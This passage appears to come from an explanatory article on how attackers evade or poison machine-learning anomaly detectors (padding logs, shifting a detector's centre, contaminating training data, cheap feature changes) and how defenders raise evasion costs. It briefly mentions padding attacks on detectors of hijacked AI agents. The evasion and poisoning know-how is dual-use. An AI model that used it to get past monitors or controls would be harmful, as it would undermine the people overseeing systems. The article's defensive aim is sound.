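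4. A tree-based classifier, trained on labelled sessions, decides whether the session is anomalous.

Ndichu and colleagues padded anomalous sessions from HDFS, a file-storage system, with benign lines. At 50% padding, the detector caught 93.5% of the anomalous sessions, down from 100%, while the false-positive rate stayed at about 0.01%. On logs from the Blue Gene/L supercomputer, the detector caught about 96% without padding and more than 92% at 50% padding.

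The drop was probably small partly because 50% padding is modest. If 50% means one added line for every two original ones, the padding moves a plain average only a third of the way to the benign average. Moving it nine tenths of the way would take nine added lines for each original line, and Ndichu and colleagues didn't test more than 50%.

Giving more weight to rare words should also help against padding, because routine lines count for less. Suppose a session has 5 unusual lines and 15 routine ones, and each unusual line has four times the weight of a routine one. If the attacker adds 10 routine lines, the unusual lines' share of the weighted average falls from 57% to 44%. In a plain average, their share would fall from 25% to 17%. Ndichu and colleagues compared weighted and plain averages only on unpadded sessions, so the size of this benefit is unknown. It would be smaller if the attacker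 padded with harmless lines that contain rare words.

The classifier had also learned from labelled anomalies, and it separated the unpadded HDFS sessions almost perfectly. Many anomalous sessions could therefore move somewhat closer to the benign data without crossing the boundary. A detector trained only on benign logs might have a smaller margin.

Ndichu and colleagues themselves call the design "inherently vulnerable" to flooding with benign lines. Padding can also do much more damage when it changes a feature the detector relies on heavily, such as output length in the tests on hijacked AI agents.

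One defense is to score each line, or each short stretch of lines, and use the highest score for the whole session. Adding benign lines can't lower that score. But a long benign session is more likely to contain an odd line, so the designer must raise the threshold to keep the same false-positive rate, which lets some weak attacks through.

The difficulty of imitating benign data gives the defender only limited protection, because an attacker needs only a match good enough to pass. Some detectors represent a web request by a profile of how often each three-byte sequence occurs in it. Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, cite a 2006 proof by Fogla and Lee that finding the byte sequence that best matches a given profile is NP-hard. For their own experiments, Kloft and Laskov approximated requests with particular profiles by joining pieces of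 recorded benign requests. This can make the requests much longer, which may itself attract attention.

### Moving the benign region

Many detectors keep learning after deployment because benign activity changes. If a detector learns from traffic that nobody has checked, an attacker can send inputs that gradually move the benign region towards a planned attack. This is a form of poisoning, which the minimum evasion cost does not cover.

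Kloft and Laskov calculate how far an attacker can move a detector that accepts everything within a fixed radius of the benign average. Each accepted input updates the average. The attacker does best by sending inputs just inside the boundary in the direction of the planned attack, since these move the average furthest while still being accepted.

If the attacker supplies all the new data, the result depends on how much weight the detector gives old data. Suppose its average has the weight of 1,000 inputs. If old data lose weight as new data arrive, the attacker can move the centre by one radius for every 1,000 inputs, without limit. If old data keep their full weight, each new input has less effect than the last, and moving the centre by three radii takes at least 19,000 inputs instead of 3,000. But this detector also adapts very slowly to real changes.

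An attacker who supplies only part of the data faces a firm limit. Let ν be the attacker's share of the new inputs. Each of those inputs pulls the centre forward by a small step proportional to the radius. Each benign input pulls it back, on average, by a step proportional to how far it has already moved. The two effects balance when the centre has moved by:

ν / (1 − ν) radii

An attacker who controls 5% of the data can move the centre by at most 0.053 radii on average, however long the attack continues. The limit is 0.18 radii with 15% of the data and one radius with 50%.

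The attack's original distance therefore limits poisoning too. To bring an attack inside the boundary from D radii outside it, the attacker needs to supply at least D malicious inputs for every benign one, or a share of D/(1 + D) of all inputs. For an attack 0.18 radii outside the boundary, the attacker needs to send at least 180 requests a day to a website that receives 1,000 benign requests a day, and 180,000 to one that receives a million.

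Kloft and Laskov tested the formula on recorded web requests and 20 types of exploit. The exploits lay between 0.058 and 0.179 radii outside the boundary, so the formula predicts that an attacker needs to control between 5.5% and 15.2% of the traffic. In a simulation of one exploit against a Microsoft web server, for which the formula predicted 15.2%, the attack failed with a 14% share and succeeded with 16%.

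The formula assumes that the detector keeps accepting all benign inputs. In practice, a shifted region leaves some of them outside, where they no longer pull the centre back. Kloft and Laskov therefore propose that the defender watch the false-positive rate and, if it rises above a limit α, restore an earlier version of the detector and stop the updates. The limit on the average shift becomes:

(ν + α(1 − ν)) / ((1 − ν)(1 − α))

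With ν at 5% and α at 0.5%, the limit is 0.058 radii instead of 0.053. This small increase puts the closest of the 20 exploits roughly within reach.

These limits apply to a detector with a single centre. Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems*, found much greater damage to some other types of detector. They used readings from SWaT, a water-treatment test plant, and trained 11 detectors on supposedly benign readings. They then contaminated the training data in three ways: adding randomly chosen attack readings, adding the attack readings closest to the benign average, and adding noise to benign readings. The added or altered readings equalled 1% to 10% of the original benign training data.

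The table gives each detector's F1 score, where 1 is perfect. The last column gives its lowest score across the 12 combinations of method and amount.

| Detector | Basis of the anomaly score | F1, clean training data | Lowest F1 after contamination |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM autoencoder | Rebuilding error over 30 consecutive readings | 0.88 | 0.44 |
| Local outlier factor | Density compared with 20 neighbours | 0.88 | 0.22 |
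| Angle-based detector | Angles to 10 neighbours | 0.87 | 0.20 |
| Autoencoder | Rebuilding error for one reading | 0.87 | 0.57 |
| Nearest neighbours | Distance to the fifth-nearest reading | 0.85 | 0.20 |
| One-class support vector machine | Position relative to a learned boundary | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| PCA | Rebuilding error from the main directions | 0.81 | 0.77 |
| Histograms | Rarity of each feature's value | 0.77 | 0.76 |
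| Cluster-based detector | Distance to clusters of readings | 0.75 | 0.57 |
| Isolation forest | Number of random splits needed | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Robust covariance | Mahalanobis distance | 0.73 | 0.60 |

Adding random attack readings equal to 1% of the training data cut the nearest-neighbour detector's performance score from 0.85 to 0.34 and the local outlier factor's from 0.88 to 0.40. The same share could move Kloft and Laskov's centre by only about 0.01 radii. Neighbour-based detectors are more vulnerable because they judge a new reading by the readings closest to it, however rare those are in the data as a whole. The nearest-neighbour detector trained on 50,000 readings, so 1% adds about 500 attack readings. If five of them resemble a later attack, that attack has five close neighbours and gets a low anomaly score.

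The test may exaggerate this effect. For every detector except the LSTM autoencoder, Ozbek and colleagues randomly split readings between training and testing, so readings from a single attack could end up in both. An added reading might have been recorded moments before a test reading. The results therefore show how a detector performs when its training data includes readings from the same attack. An attack with no readings in the training data might be much easier to catch.

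In small amounts, the attack readings closest to the benign average often did less damage than random ones. The closest readings resemble average plant behaviour, but not necessarily the attacks that the detector has to catch later. Adding noise did little harm to any detector, though the noise had a standard deviation of only 0.15 times each feature's own.

Ozbek and colleagues chose all their thresholds on clean, labelled readings, which a real plant with contaminated records might not have. They also didn't design the added readings to do as much damage as possible. PCA's scores fell only slightly in their test, but they cite earlier work in which deliberate poisoning distorted PCA detectors in particular. The stable scores are better evidence of resistance to careless record-keeping than to a skilled attacker.

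A defender can limit contamination by learning from a checked set of benign data and then freezing the detector. Ndichu and colleagues tried this with the word weights in their log detector. Contaminating the data used to compute the weights reduced the detector's F1 score on the Blue Gene/L logs from 97.7% to 97.5%, and freezing weights computed from clean data restored the original score. But a frozen detector will raise more false alarms as benign activity changes.

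The choice of detector also depends on how much the defender trusts the training records. With clean records, the local outlier factor missed 14% of attack readings in the water plant, while PCA missed 31%. But PCA is safer if the records may contain attack readings.

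## Designing detectors that make evasion expensive

A defender can make the changes an attacker needs harder to carry out, shrink the region the detector treats as benign so that attackers must alter their attacks more to fall within it, or limit what an attack can achieve while it passes as benign. Each of these usually leads to more false alarms or more missed attacks.

### Closing the cheap routes

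The minimum evasion cost is the cost of the cheapest change that gets an attack past the detector, so making other changes more expensive doesn't raise it. Suppose three changes would each work, at costs of $2, $50 and $200. If the defender makes the $50 and $200 changes ten times as expensive, the attacker can still evade detection for $2. Blocking the $2 change raises the minimum to $50.

This is why relying mostly on infrastructure features didn't raise the median cost of evading the phishing detectors, which still used the easily obtained security certificate. Besides changing the features or their prices, Allagan and colleagues suggest making the program that extracts the features harder to manipulate. A designer could also count the months since a site's first certificate instead of checking whether the site has one, so that a phisher would need months rather than an afternoon to evade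 that feature.

A feature that is expensive to change also gives little protection if the attacker can compensate by changing cheap ones. Suppose a detector uses five independent features, and an attack is 6 standard deviations too high on each. Four features cost $1 per standard deviation to lower, and the fifth costs $100. If the detector adds up the features and flags any total higher than 99% of benign totals, the threshold is 5.2. The attacker can lower the total from 30 to 5.2 by changing only the four cheap features, for about $25.

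Now suppose the detector checks each feature separately and raises an alarm if any of them is too high. To keep the overall false-positive rate at 1%, each check can flag only 0.2% of benign inputs, which puts its threshold at 2.9 standard deviations. The attacker has to lower all five features by 3.1 standard deviations, including the expensive one, and pays about $325. But separate checks miss an attack that is 2 standard deviations above the benign mean on every feature, which the detector that adds the features up would catch because the total is 10.

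The most drastic option is to drop every feature that the attacker can change. Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso (2023), in *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness*, measured the loss of accuracy on three datasets by setting all such features to zero:

| Task | Features the attacker can change | Accuracy with all features | Accuracy without them | Accuracy of guessing |
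|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding automated Twitter accounts | Account age, likes, retweets | 77.5% | 77.3% | 56.6% |
| Finding fraudulent payments | Card type, email domain, device type | 75.5% | 68.5% | 50.0% |
| Predicting which borrowers will default | 28 of the 33 features | 68.0% | 55.6% | 50.1% |

On Twitter, the changeable features added almost nothing to the other features, so a designer should leave them out. On home loans, the classifier without them was only slightly better than guessing. Kireev and colleagues report accuracy but not false-positive rates, so the table doesn't show how much of each loss in accuracy would come from false alarms.

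### Features that the attack needs

A designer can instead look for features that the attack depends on. *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features* (2017) defines a conserved feature as one that the attacker cannot change in isolation without breaking the attack. For instance, a document that attacks a computer by running a script has to contain a script.

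The study found conserved features in all three of its classifiers that used yes-or-no features. A standard statistical method for reducing the number of features did not recover them, and the classifiers it produced were not robust. This makes sense because such methods keep the features that best separate past attacks from benign inputs. Those can include features the attacker could easily drop, such as the default file name in a popular attack tool.

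Finding conserved features therefore requires knowing how the attack works. The study used these features to correct the simulated attacker in adversarial training, which trains a classifier on inputs that the attacker has altered. If the simulated attacker can change anything, the classifier learns to rely less even on features that real attackers can't remove. Holding the conserved features fixed during training substantially reduced the gap between robustness to simulated attacks and to real ones.

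The definition covers only changes to one feature at a time. A phishing page may need a form to send the victim's password, which makes the form a conserved feature. But the phisher could change two features together by deleting the form and adding a script that sends each keystroke. A designer could treat the form and the script as alternatives and measure whether the page sends typed text anywhere.

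Conserved features can also be common in benign data. Most legitimate login pages send typed text to a server, so a detector that flagged every such page would raise far too many false alarms. The feature becomes useful when combined with others, such as the age of the domain that receives the text.

### Separate benign models for each user or device

A detector trained on all users together has to accept every user's habits. Giving each user a separate model shrinks the range of behavior treated as benign for that user.

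Suppose users' average daily uploads follow a Gaussian distribution with a standard deviation of 3 units, and each user's daily uploads follow a Gaussian distribution around that user's average with a standard deviation of 1. The pooled data then has a standard deviation of √(3² + 1²), or 3.16, so a threshold that flags 1% of all user-days is 7.4 units above the overall average. An attacker who takes over a typical user's account can upload up to 7.4 extra units a day without raising an alarm. If the detector instead models that user alone and flags 1% of their days, the limit falls to 2.3 units.

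Separate models also spread false alarms more evenly. With the pooled detector, a harmless user who averages 6 units above everyone else sets off an alarm on about 9% of days. With separate thresholds, each user sets one off on 1% of days.

The difficulty is that a new user has little history. With only a few days of data, the detector knows neither the user's average nor the usual variation, and it must set a high threshold to keep false alarms at 1%. A designer can reduce the problem by starting from what other users do and giving the user's own history more weight as it grows. The table shows how far above a user's estimated average the threshold must be, in standard deviations of that user's daily uploads:

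| Days of history | Own history only | Own history combined with data on other users |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No threshold possible | 7.4 |
| 1 | No threshold possible | 3.2 |
| 2 | 39 | 2.8 |
| 5 | 4.1 | 2.5 |
| 30 | 2.5 | 2.4 |

In the combined version, which assumes that daily variation is about the same for all users, a single day of history more than halves how far an attacker can deviate undetected. The table covers only one feature. A Mahalanobis detector with 82 features needs 3,403 variances and covariances, far too many to estimate from a month of one person's activity, so a designer would probably estimate the relationships between features from all users and only the averages from each user.

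Separate models for each user are easier to poison than a shared one. If an intruder generates half of the new activity on one account, then by Kloft and Laskov's formula the intruder can move the centre of that user's model by a full radius. In a model shared by 1,000 equally active users, the same intruder controls 0.05% of the data and can hardly move the centre. A user who changes jobs or starts a new project will also set off more alarms under a separate model.

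### Learning from the less vulnerable patients

ROAST, the method tested on glucose readings, keeps one model for everyone but trains it only on the patients whom an attack affects least, plus simulated attacks on them. Elnawawy and colleagues choose those patients in three steps:

1. They simulate an attack on each patient's readings.
2. They score each altered reading by the square of the change, multiplied by a weight for how strongly that measurement is associated with the predicted outcome.
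3. They sort patients into two groups whose scores follow similar patterns over time, and keep the group with the lower typical score.

The training data includes simulated attacks to limit false alarms. A detector trained only on the benign readings of a few regular patients would learn a very narrow benign region and flag many harmless readings from everyone else.

Elnawawy and colleagues tested three main detectors on three datasets, the largest with more than 40,000 patients. The detectors caught a larger share of attacks than when trained on all patients' benign readings. The average relative increase was 16.2% when attackers had limited knowledge of the prediction model and 3.9% when they had full knowledge. The gains varied widely. A one-class support vector machine caught 89.8% more attacks on one hospital dataset, while the neural detector MAD-GAN caught no more than before under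 the full-knowledge attack.

Under the full-knowledge attack, the share of the nearest-neighbour detector's alarms that were correct dropped from 60% to 39%, while the other two detectors' alarms were as accurate as before. Harmless readings from the excluded patients had fewer close neighbours in the training data, so they looked more unusual to the nearest-neighbour detector and set off more false alarms.

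When the more vulnerable patients were left out of the training data, the share of attacks caught among them rose on average from 65% to 71% across all the attacks and detectors. That comparison doesn't cover false alarms, which are the more likely harm to patients whose normal readings the detector has never seen.

All the simulated attackers tried to fool the prediction model and ignored the anomaly detector. The results therefore show that a narrower benign region catches more attacks, but not how hard the detector is to evade. The method also caught slightly fewer attacks of one of the stronger types than detectors trained on all patients plus simulated attacks did (62% compared with 65%).

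### Training against an attacker with a budget

Adversarial training usually lets the simulated attacker move an input by a fixed distance. Kireev and colleagues give the attacker a budget in dollars instead. In their example of payment fraud, changing the type of device costs 10 cents, because software can fake it. A new email address costs 20 cents, and a different type of payment card costs $20, roughly its price on criminal markets. Training then works as follows:

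1. Take a batch of labelled transactions.
2. For each one, move the changeable features a small step in the direction that most increases the classifier's error.
3. If the total price of the changes exceeds the budget, pull the transaction back to the nearest point that the attacker can afford.
4. Repeat the steps of movement and correction several times.
5. Adjust the classifier so that it gives the right answer on the altered transactions, then take the next batch.

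A category such as card type can't change in small steps, so the training represents it as a row of zeros with a single one and allows fractions. Half a change of card, for example, costs $10. The simulated attacker can therefore make every change a real attacker can afford, plus partial changes that no real attacker could make. Training against these partial changes may make the classifier more cautious than necessary. Kireev and colleagues accept this because searching through real changes, as they do to test the finished classifier, would be too slow to repeat thousands of times during training.

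Adversarial training makes the classifier raise an alarm over a larger area around known attacks and rely less on features that attackers can change within their budget. It needs labelled attacks, so it doesn't suit a detector that learns from benign data alone.

The prices largely determine which budgets matter. An attacker with 30 cents can change both the device and the email address. A budget between 30 cents and $20 buys nothing more, and $20.30 pays for all three changes. In the tests, attackers made a profit only when they spent more than the budget assumed in training. But a classifier can't safely rely on a feature that the attacker can afford to change at will. When the assumed budget was $30, enough for all three changes, the classifier lost so much accuracy that dropping the three features worked better.

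A single budget for every attack is also unrealistic, because a thief will spend more to disguise a $2,000 payment than a $15 one. Kireev and colleagues therefore tried a second version that sets the budget for each transaction separately:

budget = value of the attack − profit the attacker insists on

Separate budgets focus the protection on the most valuable attacks. They worked much better than a single budget on the home-loan data, where a successful attack can be worth hundreds of thousands of dollars. Classifiers trained with a single budget were barely more robust against attackers who cared about profit, and training with a budget of $4,000 even increased those attackers' profits in some cases. Classifiers trained with separate budgets resisted both kinds of attacker. In one setting, they cut the attack's success rate by 40% with no loss of accuracy.

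The defender has to estimate what the attacker pays and gains, and a bad estimate can undo the benefit. Classifiers trained against a $10 budget left large profits to attackers who could spend $1,000. The estimates don't have to be exact, however. The defender can assume prices that are too low, because a classifier that resists an attacker paying those prices also resists one who has to pay more.

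### A test on household devices

*Evasion Attacks on Cost-Utility-Based Adversarial Training for Online AutoML in IoT Networks* (Nwokoye, Zaheer and colleagues, 2026) applied this kind of training to traffic from internet-connected devices. As each new record arrives, each of the five classifiers labels it, learns from it, and then learns from an altered copy designed to fool that classifier.

Changing any feature costs one unit, and the budget is a share of the number of features. The largest budget pays for changes to all of them. For the two classifiers that did best after training, both of which combine many decision trees, the results were:

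| Classifier | Training | Accuracy, unaltered records | Accuracy, largest budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leveraging bagging | Ordinary | 99.6% | 83.4% |
| Leveraging bagging | Adversarial | 99.3% | 98.5% |
| Streaming random patches | Ordinary | 99.4% | 91.4% |
| Streaming random patches | Adversarial | 99.3% | 98.5% |

The scores of the other three adversarially trained classifiers fell to between 93.3% and 96.3% at the largest budget. For all five, a 5% budget did no damage, a 10% budget did some, and larger budgets did no further damage.

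Nwokoye and colleagues attribute the levelling off to their limited search, so it doesn't prove that the trained classifiers withstand any budget. Their attacker tries each feature separately, moving it up or down by a fifth of its range, and keeps a change only if it makes the classifier's answer wrong. The search stops once the answer is wrong, because no further change can make it more wrong. The attacker discards any change that doesn't fool the classifier by itself and never tries it together with another.

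Every successful attack in the test therefore changes exactly one feature. This also explains why a 5% budget did no damage. If one change is enough and uses one unit of budget, 5% must be less than one unit, so the classifiers probably used fewer than 20 features. The curve compares an attacker who can change nothing with one who can change one feature by a fixed amount.

The classifiers had also already learned from the test records, so their accuracies look better than they would on new traffic. During the stream, the adversarially trained versions of the two best classifiers had lower and less steady accuracy than the ordinary versions. The improvement from 83.4% to 98.5% suggests that adversarial training helps against simple changes, but an attacker who changes several features together could do much better.

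### A guarantee that depends on how the attacker chooses

With conformal prediction, a detector returns a set of possible labels, such as "benign or port scan", rather than a single label. The method guarantees that the set includes the true label at least 95% of the time, or at whatever rate the designer chooses, without assuming anything about how the detector works internally.

The designer first runs the detector on flows with known labels and scores each true label as 1 minus the probability the detector gives it, so a higher score means a worse fit. With 300 such flows and a target of 95%, the cutoff is the 286th-smallest score. For a new flow, the detector returns every label that scores at or below the cutoff. If the new flow comes from the same source as the 300, its true label is as likely as theirs to fall within the cutoff.

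An attacker who alters the flow breaks that condition. The detectors in *Robust Conformal Intrusion Detection via Traffic-Aware Calibration and Attack-Orbit Invariance* were language models that read each flow as text. Random changes to the features an attacker controls reduced the share of sets containing the true label from about 95% to 39% on one dataset and 9% on another. The study restored the share to about 95% by making the same kind of random changes to the 300 flows before calculating the cutoff.

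The restored guarantee was of little practical use on two of the three datasets. On CSE-CIC-IDS2018, the sets contained an average of 4.2 of the five possible labels. In the study, any flow whose set does not contain exactly one label goes to a human analyst. At that average, at least 80% of the altered flows would need an analyst.

The guarantee is also an average over all flows, so it can hold even when results on rare attacks are poor. For the worst attack class on one dataset, only 48% of sets contained the true label. Calculating a separate cutoff for each class raised this to 98% but made the sets larger.

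An adaptive attacker can try many changes and keep the one that hurts the detector most. If each random change has a 5% chance of pushing the true label out of the set, an attacker who tries 20 independent changes succeeds 64% of the time, even though each change on its own obeys the guarantee. In the study, an attacker who could see the model's scores and chose the best of 20 changes reduced the share of sets containing the true label to about 87% for one language model and 76% to 79% for another. The loss is smaller than 64% because changes to the same flow tend to succeed or fail together.

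The study's second remedy is to build the detector only from features that the attacker can't affect, so attempts to evade it don't change its output. Removing the features that the attacker controls directly isn't enough, because others may depend on them. The method finds these by changing the controlled features at random, then removes any others that change as a result.

Five features remained for traffic from connected devices. Four describe the other side's replies, and the fifth is the flow's duration. Using only these features lowered accuracy on unaltered traffic from above 99% to between 86% and 92%, but the attacker could not reduce it further. When the detector used all features, the same attack cut accuracy to between 5% and 12%.

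That guarantee holds only if the list of unreachable features is correct, and it seems doubtful that duration belongs on it. An attacker can usually lengthen a flow by pausing before sending the last packet. The test could not reveal this weakness because its simulated attacker had the same limits as the method that chose the features.

A less strict version, which dropped the directly controlled features but kept those that depend on them, was 94% accurate on unaltered traffic and 93% accurate under attack. A defender who considers this attack realistic might prefer it, since it did better than the strict version in both conditions. The strict version would protect better against a stronger attacker who exploits the dependent features.

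### Inspecting at random to limit theft

Sometimes the defender can't make evasion impractical but can reduce what the attacker gains from it. In *Discovering Imperfectly Observable Adversarial Actions using Anomaly Detection*, Petrova, Horak and colleagues (2020) model data theft as a game. The defender sets the probability of inspecting each event, and the attacker, who knows those probabilities, picks the most profitable event. The share of benign events that the defender inspects can't exceed a fixed false-positive rate.

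If an event would bring the attacker a gain of R, and the defender inspects it with probability c, the attacker's expected gain is (1 − c)R. To hold the expected gain to V, the defender must inspect the event with a probability of at least:

c = 1 − V/R

Events worth less than V need no inspection. The defender looks for the smallest V that keeps the false-positive rate within the limit. A computer can find it by trying a value, calculating the false-positive rate, and raising V if the rate is above the limit or lowering V if the rate is below it.

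Suppose benign uploads average 10 megabytes an hour and follow an exponential distribution, and the defender may inspect 5% of them. With an ordinary threshold, the defender inspects every upload above 30 megabytes, so a thief can take just under 30 each hour without being inspected. With random inspection at the same false-positive rate, V is about 17.8 megabytes. The defender ignores uploads smaller than V and inspects 41% of 30-megabyte uploads and 82% of 100-megabyte uploads. The thief then gets at most 17.8 megabytes on average, whatever the size of the upload.

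The random rule works better because the ordinary threshold uses all its inspections on the largest uploads, which a careful thief avoids. The thief can still take 17.8 megabytes an hour, or 427 a day, without any risk of inspection. To catch that, the defender would have to add up uploads over longer periods.

In practice the defender often sees only the sum of the thief's and the user's activity. Petrova and colleagues handle this with a neural network that outputs the probability of inspection. They repeatedly search for the thief's most profitable action against the current network, then adjust the network to inspect that action more often. A penalty grows whenever the false-positive rate exceeds 5%.

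They tested it on 20,000 real queries to the domain name system, which translates website names into numerical addresses. A thief can smuggle data out of a company by hiding pieces of it in the names. Over 20 seconds, the detector measured the total length of the names, how random they looked, and how many special symbols they contained. The thief's gain was the length multiplied by the randomness.

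The thief's best expected gain against the trained network was 58.75. Against four standard anomaly detectors with the same limit on false alarms, it ranged from 85.83 (PCA) to 131.00, so the network reduced the gain by about a third compared with PCA. The thief's best plan against the network would have brought in 147 if it always succeeded, but it succeeded only about 40% of the time.

Petrova and colleagues estimated these gains by trying 30,000 possible actions, so a thief who searched better might gain somewhat more. A false-positive limit of 5% is high for most networks. With a lower limit, the defender could inspect fewer events and V would rise.

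### A procedure for the defender

A defender can combine these methods by working through each class of attack in turn.

1. **List the fixed features.** Write down what the attack must accomplish, then find a measurement of it that the attacker can't falsify. Where the attacker could achieve the same thing in several ways or through several accounts, measure the total.

2. **Price everything else.** Put a price on each edit the attacker can make to the real object, and work out which features it changes. Where the price is uncertain, use the lowest plausible figure. Keep money and waiting time separate, because an attacker may have plenty of one and none of the other.

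3. **Set the threshold by the number of alarms that analysts can handle.** If they can check 50 false alarms a day and the network produces 100,000 benign events, the false-positive rate can't exceed 0.05%. Results at 1% or 5% say little about a detector that runs at that rate.

4. **Measure survival against budget at that threshold.** Search for the cheapest disguise of each detected attack, allowing combinations of edits. Use an exact search or a certificate where the detector permits one, and treat other results as upper limits on survival.

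5. **Harden the features in the cheapest disguises and measure again.** The attacker will move to the next-cheapest route, so the defender has to repeat the search after every change. The defender should stop when the next improvement would cost more in false alarms or missed attacks than it prevents.

6. **Limit the damage from what still gets through.** Caps, delays and second approvals work even when the detector sees nothing unusual.

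The last step can matter more than further work on the detector. Suppose a bank faces two kinds of fraud, and its attackers can spend $20 on a disguise:

| | Stolen cards | Taken-over accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Caught without a disguise | 90% | 40% |
| Survival rate at $20 | 50% | 90% |
| Caught after the best disguise | 45% | 36% |
| Loss when the fraud succeeds | $400 | $5,000 |
| Expected loss per attempt | $220 | $3,200 |

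The detector has a high survival rate for taken-over accounts, but it misses most of those attacks even when they are undisguised. Making its detections impossible to evade would lower the expected loss only from $3,200 to $3,000. If the bank instead caps transfers to new payees at $500 a day, the expected loss on the first day falls to $320 with the same detector. The cap also delays honest customers who need to send a new payee more than that, so the bank should count them before choosing the amount.
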